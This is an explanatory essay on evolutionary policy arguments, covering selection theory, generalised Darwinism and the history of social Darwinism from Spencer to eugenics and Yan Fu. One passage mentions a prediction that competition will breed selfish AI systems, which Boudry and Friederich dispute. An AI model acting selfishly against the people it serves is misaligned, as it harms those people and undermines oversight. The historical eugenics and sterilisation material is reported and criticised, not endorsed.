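# Can evolutionary arguments about social and technological competition support opposed policies?

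## How an evolutionary argument gets from competition to policy

People make an evolutionary policy argument when they argue that a policy is right, or futile, because of what selection among competitors will favour. Selection here means that a population changes because some heritable variants survive or leave copies more than others. Charles Darwin published his theory of natural selection in 1859, and within a few years people were drawing policy conclusions from it. They have since used it to defend laissez-faire and state socialism, war and peace, and more recently both faster and slower development of artificial intelligence.

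In an invented example, a shipyard is about to go bankrupt and its owners ask the government for money. One adviser argues that competition between firms selects the fittest, and that a government that rescues failing firms keeps the unfit in business. The adviser concludes that the government should let the shipyard fail. We can call this the bankruptcy argument.

Another adviser makes what can be called the rescue argument. Nations compete, and competition selects the fittest. A nation that loses its shipyards in a bad year will be at the mercy of a rival that kept its own, so the government should pay to keep its shipyards open.

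Both advisers rely on the premise that competition selects the fittest, but they give the minister opposite advice about the same shipyard. Neither argument contains an obvious error. The shared premise commits anyone who accepts it to rather little, and spelling out exactly what it implies helps show where the arguments diverge.

### Three conditions and a rule

The most cited summary of natural selection comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's scheme to three conditions:

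1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
2. Differential fitness: different variants survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
3. Heredity: parents and offspring are alike in how much they contribute to later generations.

Lewontin wrote that a population will evolve as long as all three conditions hold. He left the mechanism of inheritance open, so it could be cultural as well as genetic. He also held that the argument does not require competition for scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster.

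The heredity condition is easy to overlook when the subject is firms. If bankruptcy removes the least profitable shipyards every year, but a yard's profit one year doesn't predict its profit the next, the closures won't improve the industry, because the survivors don't retain what made them survive.

Even the three conditions together do not guarantee change. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, gives a counterexample with two large and two small individuals. The large ones leave more offspring, but one of those offspring is small, so the next generation again has two of each. Offspring still tend to resemble their parents, but the imperfect inheritance cancels the large individuals' reproductive advantage.

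To get a definite prediction one has to assume more. The simplest model, which biologists call the replicator dynamics, takes a large population with just two types, A and B. Every individual makes exact copies of itself, all reproduce at once and then die, and nobody enters or leaves. Write p for the current share of type A, and wA and wB for the average number of offspring that each type leaves. Then

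new share of A = p·wA / (p·wA + (1−p)·wB)

The numerator is the number of A's offspring, and the denominator is the number of everyone's offspring. If A starts at 50% of the population and has a fitness of 1.1 against 1.0 for B, its share after one generation is 0.55 / 1.05, or 52.4%. After ten generations it is about 72%. A type that starts at 1% with the same advantage needs about 48 generations to reach half the population. For shipyards, that would take about 48 years if a generation lasts a year, or 480 years if it lasts a decade.

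Only the ratio of the two fitnesses affects the shares. Fitnesses of 1.1 and 1.0 give the fitter type a 52.4% share, and so do 2.2 and 2.0, where both types are growing, and 0.99 and 0.90, where both are dying out. A type can therefore gain share in every round of selection and still go extinct, or lose share in every round while its numbers grow. So the rescue argument's threat, that a nation that falls behind is finished, needs an extra premise about scarcity, that one nation's gain is another's loss. That premise is sometimes true, and *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) even treats reproductive competition as a core attribute of the clearest cases of natural selection, which is a stricter standard than Lewontin's. But someone has to show that the premise holds in the case at hand.

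The rule also redistributes only what already exists, while people who make the bankruptcy argument usually promise something new, such as better ships. The botanist Hugo de Vries objected in the 1900s that selection is merely a sieve, since a change must arise before anything can sort it. Godfrey-Smith replies that selection can make a new variant more likely to arise. If design Y is a short step from design X and a long way from design W, then a population with many Xs has many more places where Y might turn up. But the Xs have to increase in absolute number, and a larger share of a shrinking total isn't enough. Closing bad shipyards therefore does nothing for invention by itself, though the growth of good ones might help.

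### Fitness and luck

Fitness here means the rate at which a unit persists or leaves copies in a given environment. Herbert Spencer introduced the term to evolutionary theory in 1864 to mean being well fitted to one's surroundings, but it has kept its everyday sense of health and vigour, which causes confusion. A unit can be fit without having merit. For example, a shipyard that survives because its owner is friends with a government minister is fit in that environment.

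Biologists use "fitness" in two senses that a policy argument can easily confuse. Realised fitness is the number of offspring an individual actually leaves. Fitness as a propensity is the number it could be expected to leave, so an organism with an even chance of leaving no offspring or ten has an expected fitness of five, whichever happens. If "fittest" refers to realised fitness, "competition selects the fittest" means little more than "those that survive, survive", and no policy follows from it. If it refers to propensity, the premise is more than a tautology, but it holds only on average.

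Drift is change in a population that results from chance rather than differences in fitness. If ten shipyards have identical prospects, five riveting their hulls and five welding them, and a flood closes two of the riveters, the welders' share rises from 50% to 62.5%. Someone who put the survivor counts into the update rule would get a fitness of 1.0 for welding and 0.6 for riveting. The rule would fit perfectly, even though welding did not cause the increase.

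Godfrey-Smith is somewhat suspicious of a sharp line between selection and drift, because chance events such as floods have ordinary causes too. He thinks there is sometimes more pattern in who does well and sometimes less. His doubt about the metaphysics is reasonable, but the practical warning about chance still holds. Chance tends to average out over thousands of corner shops but not over half a dozen great powers, so if one power ends a century on top, that is weak evidence that its institutions put it there.

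### More and less Darwinian

Godfrey-Smith treats selection as a matter of degree rather than something that either happens or doesn't. His 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* places evolving populations in a space with several dimensions, where textbook cases occupy one region and marginal cases lie at varying distances from it. Three of the dimensions matter most for policy arguments.

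Copying fidelity is how closely offspring resemble their parents. When it is very low, small improvements get lost before others can build on them.

A fitness landscape can be pictured as a map on which each possible design is a point and the height of the point is the design's fitness. On a smooth landscape, a small change in design makes a small difference to fitness, so a population can climb by short steps. On a rugged one, every neighbour of a tolerable design may be much worse, so the population stays where it is even if a far better design lies beyond them.

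The remaining dimension is how much success depends on a unit's intrinsic traits. An animal that outruns predators because of its long legs scores high, while one that survives because lightning struck the next tree scores low.

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich use this framework to dispute a prediction that competition will breed selfish AI systems. Their examples of marginal cases are also useful for older arguments. Empires and human societies, for example, expand and contract at different rates but have no clearly defined events of reproduction, and a computer virus may copy itself without ever mutating. Boudry and Friederich also consider how far intelligent agents direct the process, which Lewontin's conditions leave out. Engineers who roughly understand a machine can redesign it in one leap, and they borrow freely from rival machines. The more they direct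 the process in these ways, the less it resembles textbook natural selection.

A similar process occurs when a central mechanism keeps what works. *Evolution and Natural Selection* points out that in trial-and-error learning, the brain registers a good result and generates the successful behaviour again; the behaviour does not itself produce more behaviours. A ministry that tries ten training schemes and funds the best one is more like a brain in this respect than like a population of rabbits.

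On this scale, the argument from competition among shipyards ranks higher than the argument from competition among nations. Shipyards are fairly numerous, open and close, and keep their working methods from year to year, even if they copy each other's methods loosely. Nations are few, seldom reproduce in any clear sense, and have governments that change course on purpose. This does not refute the argument for rescuing the shipyard, since a rival power may overrun a country that cannot build ships. But the evidence for it is ordinary facts about fleets and invasions, and the word "selection" adds little.

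### Whether the theory reaches firms and institutions

Economists have argued for two decades about whether Darwin's principles apply to social and technological competition. The view that they do is called generalised Darwinism, and its main advocates are Geoffrey Hodgson and Thorbjørn Knudsen. Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), in *Why We Need a Generalized Darwinism*, begin by describing a population of entities that differ from one another, face local scarcity, and can retain solutions to their problems and pass them on. Business firms fit the description, with habits and routines in the place of genes. Anyone who wants to explain how such a population changes must explain where its variety comes from (variation), how it preserves useful solutions (inheritance), and why some members last longer or leave more copies than others (selection). In their view, human planning does not remove the need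 for these explanations, because plans are themselves a source of variety and are still subject to selection.

*In Defence of Generalized Darwinism* (Aldrich, Hodgson and colleagues, 2008) responds to the objection that this argument rests on a loose analogy between companies and animals. It argues that evolutionary principles can be generalised to cover both without relying on such an analogy. Newton's laws of motion similarly cover both planets and billiard balls, even though the two differ in detail.

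Hodgson and Knudsen acknowledge that principles this general explain very little on their own, and call them necessary but never sufficient. For example, natural selection alone cannot explain why some birds are dull and others brightly coloured, because it can produce either result depending on the circumstances. A biologist might explain dull plumage by predators and the need for camouflage, and bright plumage by competition for mates.

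The critics think that this concession gives away the game. Ulrich Witt, an evolutionary economist, argues that universal Darwinism is neither necessary nor well suited to subjects outside biology. He prefers what he calls a continuity hypothesis: natural evolution produced human beings and still limits what they can do, but within those limits economic change follows rules of its own. Levit, Hossfeld and Witt (2011), in *Can Darwinism be “Generalized” and of what use would this be?*, add a historical point. The three abstract principles were never what separated Darwinian biologists from their opponents. The specific hypotheses did that work, and in economics too, they argue, such hypotheses neither follow from the principles nor become easier to find with their help. Three years later Levit, Hossfeld and colleagues (2014), in *Generalized Darwinism as an Economical Theory*, called the approach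 "both restrictive and empty", restrictive because it shuts out rival mechanisms such as evolution by sudden leaps without examining whether they suit economic change. (The two charges sit awkwardly together. If Darwin's opponents could accept the three principles, the principles can't be what shuts the opponents' mechanisms out.)

Part of the disagreement is about how much learning and selection each contribute. Witt thinks that new practices spread through an economy mainly because people learn them, and that the elimination of those who don't is secondary. Aldrich and colleagues answer that this is a claim about the relative size of two terms in the Price equation, which splits the change in a population's average into a part due to selection and a part due to changes during transmission. Testing it would require measurements in each industry. Aldrich and colleagues also credit the framework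 with imposing some discipline, since writers who use it must name the units and trace their history.

The critics seem to have the stronger case so far on usefulness, because a framework that relies on other people for all its specific hypotheses has not yet explained much. But both camps agree that one cannot get a prediction about shipyards from "firms vary, inherit and undergo selection" without a good deal more information about shipyards, and for policy this agreement matters more than the dispute.

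### The chain of premises

That further information falls under five questions: what is the unit, what does the environment reward, how fast is selection, where does it lead, and is that good? An evolutionary policy argument has to answer each one, whether or not its author notices. Written out in full, the argument looks like this:

1. The things whose survival and copying we should count are units of kind U.
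2. In the present environment, units with trait T persist or leave copies at a higher rate than units without it.
3. Selection will spread T soon enough to matter, and before learning, imitation or design changes the picture.
4. If the process continues, it leads to outcome O.
5. O is good (or bad), and policy P secures it (or prevents it) at a cost worth paying.

Therefore, adopt P.

The first four premises are about how the world is, and the last combines a value judgement with a practical claim. Here is the shipyard example again, with the gaps filled in as each adviser would probably fill them.

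| Question | Bankruptcy argument | Rescue argument |
|---|---|---|
| What is the unit? | The firm | The nation |
| What does the environment reward? | Building ships cheaply and well | Keeping heavy industry through a slump |
| How fast is selection? | Bad yards close within a few years, sooner than their managers would learn | A rival could strike before the country rebuilt its yards |
| Where does it lead? | To an industry of efficient yards | To the dominance of nations that kept their yards |
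| Is that good? | Yes, and cheaper ships are worth the lost jobs | Not if we are among the losers, and safety is worth the taxes |

The advisers agree on one sentence but disagree on everything in the table. It is also possible to change one answer in a column and keep the others. If the firm is still the unit but the environment rewards political connections, letting yards fail leaves the country with the best-connected ones, and someone who wants good ships has a reason to intervene. If managers copy a better method within a year of seeing it, the industry improves whether or not any firm goes bankrupt, and the case for letting the yard close needs another basis, perhaps the cost to taxpayers.

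Selection alone does not supply an answer in the bottom row. Hodgson and Knudsen, who have reason to favor Darwinian explanation, state that the outcomes of selection are not necessarily moral or just, and need not be optimal or even better than what came before. Any efficiency they have is only tolerable, and is relative to the given environment.

Arguments that a policy is futile claim that selection will bring about outcome O whatever the government does, rather than that O is good. On this view, a yard rescued today will fail tomorrow. The argument assumes that the policy leaves the selection environment unchanged, but policies often change it. Aldrich and colleagues observe that political communities can change the "rules of the game" and so replace natural selection with purposeful selection. For example, bankruptcy law is part of the environment in which firms survive or fail, so a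 government that rewrites it changes what helps a firm survive.

### Three ways for a theory to end up on both sides

People have used evolution to support opposite causes. That history alone does not show that evolutionary arguments can prove anything, or that everyone who makes them is just justifying the politics they already had, though people often draw these conclusions. There are three situations to distinguish.

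Contested use means only that people on opposed sides have invoked the same theory. One can establish this by reading what they wrote.

An argument is underspecified when its stated premises fit opposed policies until someone supplies a missing fact. We can test for this by holding the stated premises fixed and varying something they leave out. For example, we can apply the bankruptcy argument, in its original three-sentence form, to two imaginary countries. In one, shipyards fail because they build bad ships. In the other, they fail because a banking panic has cut off credit, and only the yards that happened to have cash survive. In both countries, firms compete, the survivors are the fittest in the sense defined above, and a rescue would save the unfit. Yet the argument's advice looks sensible in the first country and doubtful in the second. The missing fact is what the environment rewarded,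 and an economist could look for it by comparing the prices charged for similar ships before the panic by yards that failed and yards that survived.

Residual disagreement is disagreement over policy that remains after all the facts are agreed, because values differ. Suppose both advisers come to accept the same forecast that, without a rescue, ships will be 5% cheaper in ten years and 4,000 people will spend two years out of work. One thinks the cheaper ships are worth the unemployment, and the other does not. One may still persuade the other, but further study of shipyards will not settle their disagreement.

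When people use the same argument to support opposed policies, one side may have made a mistake, so their disagreement does not show that the argument is underspecified. If two engineers both cite Newton's mechanics, one to show that a bridge will stand and the other to show that it will fall, one of them has made an error. Similarly, the rescue argument might rest on the claim that rescued shipyards recover. If nearly all of them close within two years anyway, the argument has a false premise rather than a missing one.

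Contested use also does not show that any disagreement would remain once the facts were settled. The two advisers may both want a prosperous country that nobody invades, and disagree only about how likely an invasion is. Their dispute might sound like a clash between liberty and solidarity, yet end once they have a decent estimate of the rival's naval strength.

The inferences also fail in the other direction. An argument can be badly underspecified without being contested, if everybody in a given period happens to draw the same conclusion from it. An argument can also have both of the deeper problems at once. If the advisers learned the missing fact about the banking panic, they might find that they also disagree about the 4,000 jobs. Nobody can tell how much disagreement will remain until the missing facts are known, which is a reason to look for them before declaring that a dispute comes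 down to values.

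## The opposed policies Social Darwinists defended

"Social Darwinism" is the usual name for attempts to draw lessons for society from natural selection. It is also an insult. Critics and historians have applied it to opponents of poor relief, advocates of state planning, generals and anarchists, hardly any of whom accepted the name.

Readers could find support for either competition or solidarity in Darwin's own remarks. The philosopher Ruse (2017), in *Evolutionary Biology and Beliefs*, quotes an 1872 letter in which Darwin complained that trade unions wanted good and bad workmen to earn the same wages. Darwin feared that co-operative societies would exclude competition too, and called this a great evil for human progress. Yet a year earlier, in *The Descent of Man*, he had written that a high standard of morality gives an individual little or no advantage over others in the same tribe,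 but gives the tribe an immense advantage over other tribes. Sanchez (2019), in *Darwin's politics of selection*, attributes such opposed readings partly to the concepts of "struggle for existence" and "survival of the fittest", which are open enough for individualists and socialists alike to read their politics into them.

### Poverty and regulation

Herbert Spencer (1820–1903) was probably the most influential English writer on evolution and society in the late nineteenth century. In *Social Statics* (1851), published eight years before Darwin's theory, he argued that governments should not support the poor. He attacked the Poor Law, under which English parishes taxed householders to support paupers. Spencer believed that hardship drives lazy people to work and thins out the reckless. He thought public relief lets the reckless multiply and makes it harder for the hard-working people who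 pay for it to raise families of their own.

When Spencer returned to the subject in 1884, he could cite Darwin. In *The Sins of Legislators*, he argued that parents in the higher species help their young in proportion to how helpless they are, because otherwise the young would die. Adults live under the reverse rule and thrive according to their abilities. A species that treated its adults like infants, he wrote, would degenerate and lose out to its rivals. Spencer likened a human society competing with other societies to a variety of a species, and concluded that a state that taxes capable adults to support incapable ones will sooner or later be unable to compete. He exempted private charity, since he expected people who give their own money to choose more carefully whom they help. In a companion essay, *The Coming Slavery*, he complained that the public pictures all the poor as deserving.

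Spencer wants to protect competition among individuals, but the harm he warns of falls on the society. His argument therefore needs the premise that the people who prosper in a market are also the people a society needs when it competes with others. Military recruitment gives some reason to doubt that premise. *Darwin & Politics*, from Christ's College, Cambridge, describes how people in Britain became alarmed that unhealthy workers made poor soldiers, and blamed the workers' bad health on inferior stock. If low wages and bad housing caused the bad health instead, some of the public help that Spencer opposed would have made the country a stronger competitor.

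Spencer also relied on a different mechanism from Darwin's. Leonard (2009) explains in *Origins of the myth of social Darwinism* that Spencer was a Lamarckian who thought that people under pressure improve their skills by conscious effort and that their children inherit the improvement. On this view, hardship does much of its good by training people, and doesn't need to kill anyone. In 1889 the biologist August Weismann found that mice whose tails he had cut off still had pups with normal tails, and many people took this as a refutation. It was a poor test of Spencer's version, because the mice had lost their tails to injury rather than disuse. Biologists later gave up on this kind of Lamarckian inheritance for other reasons. Without it, Spencer could still say that hard-pressed parents teach their children good habits, but schools can teach those habits too.

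William Graham Sumner, a professor at Yale, was Spencer's best-known American ally. He wrote that a drunkard in the gutter "is just where he ought to be", and he defended millionaires as products of natural selection. But Leonard notes that Sumner also opposed the tariffs that protected American manufacturers, and in 1909 accused the Republican Party of conspiring to hold power for plutocratic ends. He would presumably have let the shipyard go bankrupt, whoever owned it.

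The Scottish philosopher David Ritchie answered this school in *Darwinism and Politics*, which reached its second edition in 1891. Ritchie's politics were liberal and Fabian (the Fabians were British socialists who wanted gradual reform through the state). He accepted that selection operates in society, but he argued that social institutions could be selected too. A law or a school system can spread or disappear without anybody dying. According to an early review reproduced by the bookseller AbeBooks, Ritchie also argued that people act consciously and that their efforts may speed up "natural" forces as well as resist them. He wanted these efforts to take the form of legal institutions, because laws give effect to opinion and also educate people. On this reasoning, factories and the Acts of Parliament that limit their working hours are equally part of social evolution.

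Spencer had a reply to this kind of argument, though it owed little to Darwin. He thought that societies grow and cannot be manufactured, so legislators cannot foresee what their laws will do. One example in his 1884 essay is shipwrecks. Parliament had passed one safety measure after another since 1836, and the annual cost of administering them had risen from £17,000 to £73,000. Yet the Board of Trade admitted that Britain had lost more ships and lives since 1876 than before. Spencer's figures don't account for any growth in shipping, so they don't show that the laws failed. Still, a statistician could check whether they did, and a pattern of failure across many laws would have counted against Ritchie's programme whatever the unit of selection.

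Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, was a socialist. According to Ruse, Wallace heard the reformer Robert Owen speak in adolescence and stayed committed to socialism for life. He thought the struggle for existence took place between groups and that an adaptation could work against an individual if it helped the group. In 1900 he wrote that the state, acting through local authorities, had a duty to organise production. Workers would first produce what they needed themselves and only then trade for luxuries.

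Wallace also answered the worry that helping the poor would stop selection among individuals. In his 1890 essay *Human Selection*, he argued that in a more equal society, women who did not need to marry for money would choose better husbands, and that their choices would improve the population without any official deciding who could have children. He and Spencer both believed that existing institutions interfered with healthy selection, but Spencer blamed the Poor Law and Wallace blamed inequality of wealth. Darwin had also admitted that, because of inherited wealth, children "do not by any means start fair", but he considered this far from an unmixed evil, because the arts could not progress without accumulated capital.

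Eugenicists wanted officials to decide who should have children. Francis Galton, Darwin's cousin, coined the word "eugenics" for improving the population by influencing who reproduces. Some of the keenest eugenicists were on the left. Sidney Webb, a leading Fabian, wrote that no consistent eugenicist could believe in laissez-faire, since he "must interfere, interfere, interfere!"

Leonard documents how American progressives used the same ideas to argue for labour laws. The economist John Commons and the sociologist Edward Ross claimed that industrial capitalism was selecting the wrong people. They argued that jobs went to the workers who would accept the lowest standard of living, so immigrants they considered racially inferior would displace workers they considered superior. Spencer thought labour markets rewarded ability and prudence, whereas Ross thought similar markets rewarded a willingness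 to live on very little.

Royal Meeker, later the US Commissioner of Labor, regarded the jobs lost to a minimum wage as a benefit. Economists now usually discuss a minimum wage as a way to help low-paid workers, and treat any job losses as a drawback. Meeker wrote in 1910 that it was better for the state to support inefficient workers completely and stop them from having children than to subsidise their wages. In 1913 Henry Seager of Columbia University proposed that people who could not earn the minimum even after special training should count as "defectives", and that the state should isolate or sterilise those with undesirable heredity. According to Christ's College, American authorities eventually sterilised about 60,000 people by force.

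Seager's argument depended on the premise that low earnings reveal an inherited defect. That premise was wrong as a general rule. Most human characteristics depend on many genes, and differences in schooling, food and housing can produce large differences in earnings between people with the same genes. A eugenicist who accepted this would have had no factual case for sterilising people who failed Seager's test. Someone could also have rejected the policy, whatever the genetics showed, on the ground that the state has no right to sterilise these people.

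### War and peace

The British economist Walter Bagehot applied selection to nations in *Physics and Politics* (1872). He argued that stronger nations had always conquered or destroyed their weaker neighbours and had spread their superior customs in the process. He attributed their strength to discipline. As Christ's College observes, this contradicts the laissez-faire version, in which individual freedom makes a society strong. But Bagehot was mostly explaining how nations had formed. He thought the rigid customs that had once held tribes together later stopped them from improving, and he recommended government by discussion for his own time. Hodgson (2004), in *Social Darwinism in Anglophone Academic Journals*, describes him as a defender of liberal democracy and social reform.

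Karl Pearson drew a harsher conclusion in *National Life from the Standpoint of Science*, a lecture he gave in 1900, during the Boer War. Pearson was a founder of modern statistics, a eugenicist and a socialist. He saw the nation as an organised whole that could stay efficient only by recruiting most of its next generation from what he called the better stocks and by competing abroad. By competition he meant war with "inferior" races and a struggle with equal ones for trade routes, raw materials and food. He wanted less conflict between classes so that the nation would be stronger against outsiders. Spencer had also warned that a society must hold its own against its rivals, but had concluded that individuals within it should compete more freely.

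The Prussian general Friedrich von Bernhardi made a blunter case in *Germany and the Next War*, published shortly before 1914. He called war a biological necessity and said that without it, weak and decaying peoples would choke the growth of healthy ones. Some reformers held similar views. Lester Frank Ward, an American sociologist who wanted society to plan its own development, wrote in 1903 that "war has been the chief and leading condition of human progress".

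Spencer detested militarism. He divided societies into a militant type, organised for war, and an industrial type, organised around voluntary exchange, and he hoped that industrial societies would replace militant ones. He accepted that war selects people for certain traits. In his *Principles of Sociology* he wrote that survival of the fittest gives a militant society citizens who trust their rulers completely and submit to them in everything, and he saw this as a reason to want less war. In 1884 he remarked that the people who could not bear to see the idle go hungry at home were often the same people who cheered on wars abroad. Sumner publicly opposed the Spanish-American War of 1898.

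In *Mutual Aid* (1902), Peter Kropotkin, a Russian anarchist and geographer, treated the struggle for existence as "a struggle against adverse circumstances". As a young man he had travelled through Siberia looking for the fierce competition within species that Darwin's followers had led him to expect. He mostly saw animals contending with snow, frost and hunger, and he noticed that those that helped each other coped better. In the book he gave examples of cooperation from animal herds, medieval guilds and modern voluntary societies. He concluded that people could live together without either a state or capitalist competition.

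Another argument against war relied on much of the eugenicists' biology. David Starr Jordan, a biologist and the president of Stanford University, objected to the First World War because the fittest men would die in it while weaker men stayed at home. Vernon Kellogg, a zoologist at Stanford, made a similar case and looked for evidence in French conscription records from around the time of the Napoleonic wars.

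To illustrate the effect, suppose a country has 1,000 young men, half of them sturdy. The army takes 400 of the sturdy men and 100 of the others, and a quarter of the soldiers from each group die. That leaves 400 sturdy men and 475 others, so the sturdy share falls from 50% to about 46%. The change in the next generation would be smaller, because children also inherit from their mothers and sturdiness depends partly on food. The role of food also makes the French records hard to interpret, since children who grow up during a long war may be short because they were hungry.

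Jordan's argument does not refute Pearson's, because a war can kill a nation's strongest men and still enlarge its territory if the nation wins. Selection within the nation and selection between nations then work in opposite directions. Choosing between Jordan's and Pearson's policies requires knowing how large each effect is and how long it lasts, and deciding whether more territory is worth the deaths.

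Kellogg later changed sides and supported the American war effort. While doing relief work in occupied Belgium, he spent evenings talking with German officers, who told him that nations, like species, must fight for survival. Without accepting their biology, he decided that people who believed it had to be defeated by force.

### Which premises the authors disputed

The table gives each author's answers in a simplified form. "Direction" means where the author thought selection would lead if nothing changed.

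| Author | Unit | What the environment rewards | Direction | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spencer | Individuals, and through them societies | Ability and foresight in industrial societies, obedience in militant ones | Progress towards peaceful cooperation, if the state does not interfere | No compulsory poor relief, no wars of conquest |
| Sumner | Individuals | Thrift and competence in an open market | The capable rise and the feckless fail | No state aid, no protective tariffs, no empire |
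| Ritchie | Institutions as well as people | Institutions that serve a society well | Depends on conscious effort | Reform by legislation |
| Wallace | Groups | Cooperation between groups' members, though existing society rewards wealth | Improvement, once women can choose freely | Socialism and women's independence |
| Ross and Seager | Races and family lines | High birth rates and willingness to live on low wages | Degeneration | Immigration limits, sterilisation |
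| Bagehot | Nations | Discipline in early history, discussion later | From rigid custom to free debate | Liberal government |
| Pearson | Nations | Good stock and internal unity | Dominance of efficient nations | Eugenics and less class conflict at home, struggle abroad |
| Bernhardi | Nations | Military strength | Decay unless nations fight | Preparation for war |
| Kropotkin | Groups and species | Mutual aid against a harsh environment | More extensive cooperation | Anarchism |
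| Jordan and Kellogg | Individuals within a nation | In wartime, being unfit for service | Physical decline | Peace |

Spencer and Ritchie both believed in social evolution, but they disagreed about whether deliberate legislation is part of it and whether legislators know enough to improve on existing arrangements. Spencer and the eugenicists agreed that the population's inherited qualities mattered a great deal. They disagreed about how an unregulated market affects those qualities. Pearson and Kropotkin both valued cooperation within a group, but Pearson thought the main danger came from other nations, while Kropotkin thought it came from the weather and food shortages.

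Spencer and Bernhardi, by contrast, both expected frequent war to favour obedient and well-organised nations. Bernhardi admired such nations and Spencer did not, and a better record of who won which battles could not have settled that disagreement.

### Japan and China

The doctrine soon reached East Asia, where readers applied it to their own disputes. In several books in the 1870s, the Japanese scholar Katō Hiroyuki defended natural rights, the idea that people are born with rights that no government gives them. In 1881 he withdrew these books from sale, and the next year he published *A New Theory of Human Rights*, in which he called natural rights a delusion. He now argued that people are naturally unequal, that the strong prevail over the weak, and that people have rights only because powerful rulers found reasons to grant them.

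Katō introduced his new theory while a popular movement was citing natural rights to demand an elected parliament. He held high office at Tokyo University, and his theory implied that the government could extend rights gradually and did not owe them to anyone. Members of the movement also cited an evolutionist, Herbert Spencer. They read his *Social Statics* in an 1881 translation whose Japanese title referred to equal rights, and they took from it the principle that each person should be as free as is compatible with the same freedom for others. So within the same few years, both sides used European writers on social evolution, Katō to dismiss natural rights and the movement to demand them.

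In China the theory arrived as a warning about national survival. Yan Fu, who had studied at the naval college in Greenwich, began translating Thomas Henry Huxley's *Evolution and Ethics* after Japan defeated China in 1895, and he published his version in 1898. Huxley's lecture was an odd choice for this purpose, because it argued that ethical progress depends on resisting the struggle for existence rather than imitating it. But Yan added long commentaries that often sided with Spencer against Huxley, and many readers took away the simpler message that nations compete, the fit survive, and China had to reform or perish.

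Yan wanted reforms that would improve the physical strength, knowledge and morals of the Chinese people. The historian Benjamin Schwartz argued in 1964 that Yan valued the individual freedom Spencer championed mainly because he thought it would make the nation powerful. Spencer, by contrast, had defended limits on the state and expected military competition to fade away.

Katō and Yan both stressed that the strong defeat the weak, but they reached opposed conclusions because they applied the principle differently. Katō applied it mostly to people within one country and argued for patience, which favoured those already in power. Yan applied it to countries, and because his own was losing, he argued for urgent reform.

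### The historians' dispute

Many readers know social Darwinism through the historian Richard Hofstadter's *Social Darwinism in American Thought* (1944). Hofstadter presented Spencer and Sumner as the leading social Darwinists and the progressive reformers as their critics. He attached the label to free-market economics, and the association persisted.

Leonard argues that Hofstadter's book contains two accounts of social Darwinism. In one, Hofstadter, who disliked laissez-faire, used "social Darwinism" as a term of abuse for it. In the other, he recorded that a "Darwinist collectivism" took over after about 1890, which reformers used to justify eugenics, racism and empire. He even concluded that Darwinism was "a neutral instrument, capable of supporting opposite ideologies". Later writers mostly forgot this second account. Leonard searched JSTOR, a database of academic journals, for Hofstadter's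 terms for the individualist and collectivist versions. They appeared only fourteen times between 1944 and 2007, including eight times in reviews of the book.

The confusion persists. In 2007 the *New York Times* reported that social Darwinists such as Spencer had used evolution to justify colonialism and imperialism. A week later it printed a correction because Spencer had opposed both.

Robert Bannister, who published a book on the subject in 1979, is the most prominent historian to have revised Hofstadter's account. He argued that Darwinian defences of laissez-faire had been rare in America and that reformers had mostly used the label "Social Darwinism" against their opponents. Businessmen who defended the economic order were much more likely to appeal to religion, the common good or the self-made man than to Darwin.

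O'Connell and Ruse, in *Social Darwinism*, find the term "social Darwinism" as early as 1877, in a technical discussion of Irish landholding. In 1880 the French anarchist Émile Gautier used it as the title of a tract against people who cited Darwin in support of capitalism. He argued that the correct application of Darwin to society was cooperation.

Hodgson then searched JSTOR for "social Darwinism" and its variants, and read the early results to see whether each author approved of the doctrine. Of more than 42,000 articles and reviews published up to 1914, only nine mentioned social Darwinism before the war broke out, while 2,786 mentioned Spencer. Only one of the nine approved, a 1907 paper by Collin Wells that defended eugenics under that name. Ward, who had agreed to comment on the paper, was surprised to find that it wasn't about conflict between races and nations. The term did not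 appear in the journals between 1925 and 1931. No article in the database called Spencer a social Darwinist until 1937, more than thirty years after his death.

Hodgson also has an explanation for the delay. In the early twentieth century, writers used the label mainly for people who justified war, and Spencer and Sumner were known to oppose it. In the 1930s the sociologist Talcott Parsons stretched the label to cover almost any use of biology in social science. Then the war against Nazism made pacifism less attractive to intellectuals, so opposing war no longer protected anyone from the label. The number of articles mentioning social Darwinism rose from five in 1943 to sixteen in 1945.

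Leonard later counted 49 articles and reviews that used the term between 1916 and 1943, and 4,258 between 1944 and May 2007. This roughly 87-fold increase exaggerates the change, because the database holds far more material from the later period. As a proportion of the items in the database, use of the term rose nearly eightfold, from about one in 4,400 to about one in 580.

These counts are good evidence of how English-language academic journals used the label "social Darwinism", but much weaker evidence of how many people argued from natural selection to policy. A writer could make such an argument without using the term, and could make it in a newspaper, a sermon or a German military book. Hodgson says that a wrong label does not mean there was nothing to label. The claim that Darwinian defences of laissez-faire were rare rests on Bannister's reading of the sources, and a word search alone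 could not establish it.

In a 1997 history of European and American thought, Mike Hawkins defended the concept of Social Darwinism, describing it as a world view with a few shared assumptions. Biological laws govern humans as well as other organisms, the pressure of population on resources produces a struggle for existence, useful traits spread through inheritance, and this process explains social life and the human mind as well as the body. These assumptions don't specify, among other things, which units struggle or whether cooperation helps them. On this account, socialist and pacifist versions are consistent with the concept, because the world view never implied a particular politics. Hodgson objects that Hawkins is among those who think Darwinism has built-in ideological problems and want to keep it out of social science.

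This dispute is partly about the definition of "social Darwinist". If the term means a defender of laissez-faire who reasons from Darwin, the revisionists are right that there were few of them and that Spencer is an awkward example. If it means anyone who holds Hawkins's assumptions, there were many, and they disagreed about nearly every policy. The wider definition fits the material in the table better, but the label is then almost useless for guessing what someone wanted the government to do.

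### What the record proves

The historical record shows beyond reasonable doubt that people have used evolutionary arguments to defend opposed policies. It also gives a reason for suspicion, because several of these writers formed their political views before they had the theory. For Spencer and Wallace, the biology came later and agreed with what they already believed. Spencer had condemned the Poor Law by 1851, and in 1884 he wrote that a third of a century had given him no reason to retreat. Wallace was drawn to socialism as a boy, well before he thought of natural selection.

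So learning only that someone has an evolutionary argument for a policy should not make a reader much more confident in the policy, because an able opponent could probably have produced one for the other side. But once the premises are stated, the reader can check them, and the author's motives no longer matter much. Hodgson likewise argues that the politics of the people who propose a theory have no bearing on whether it is true.

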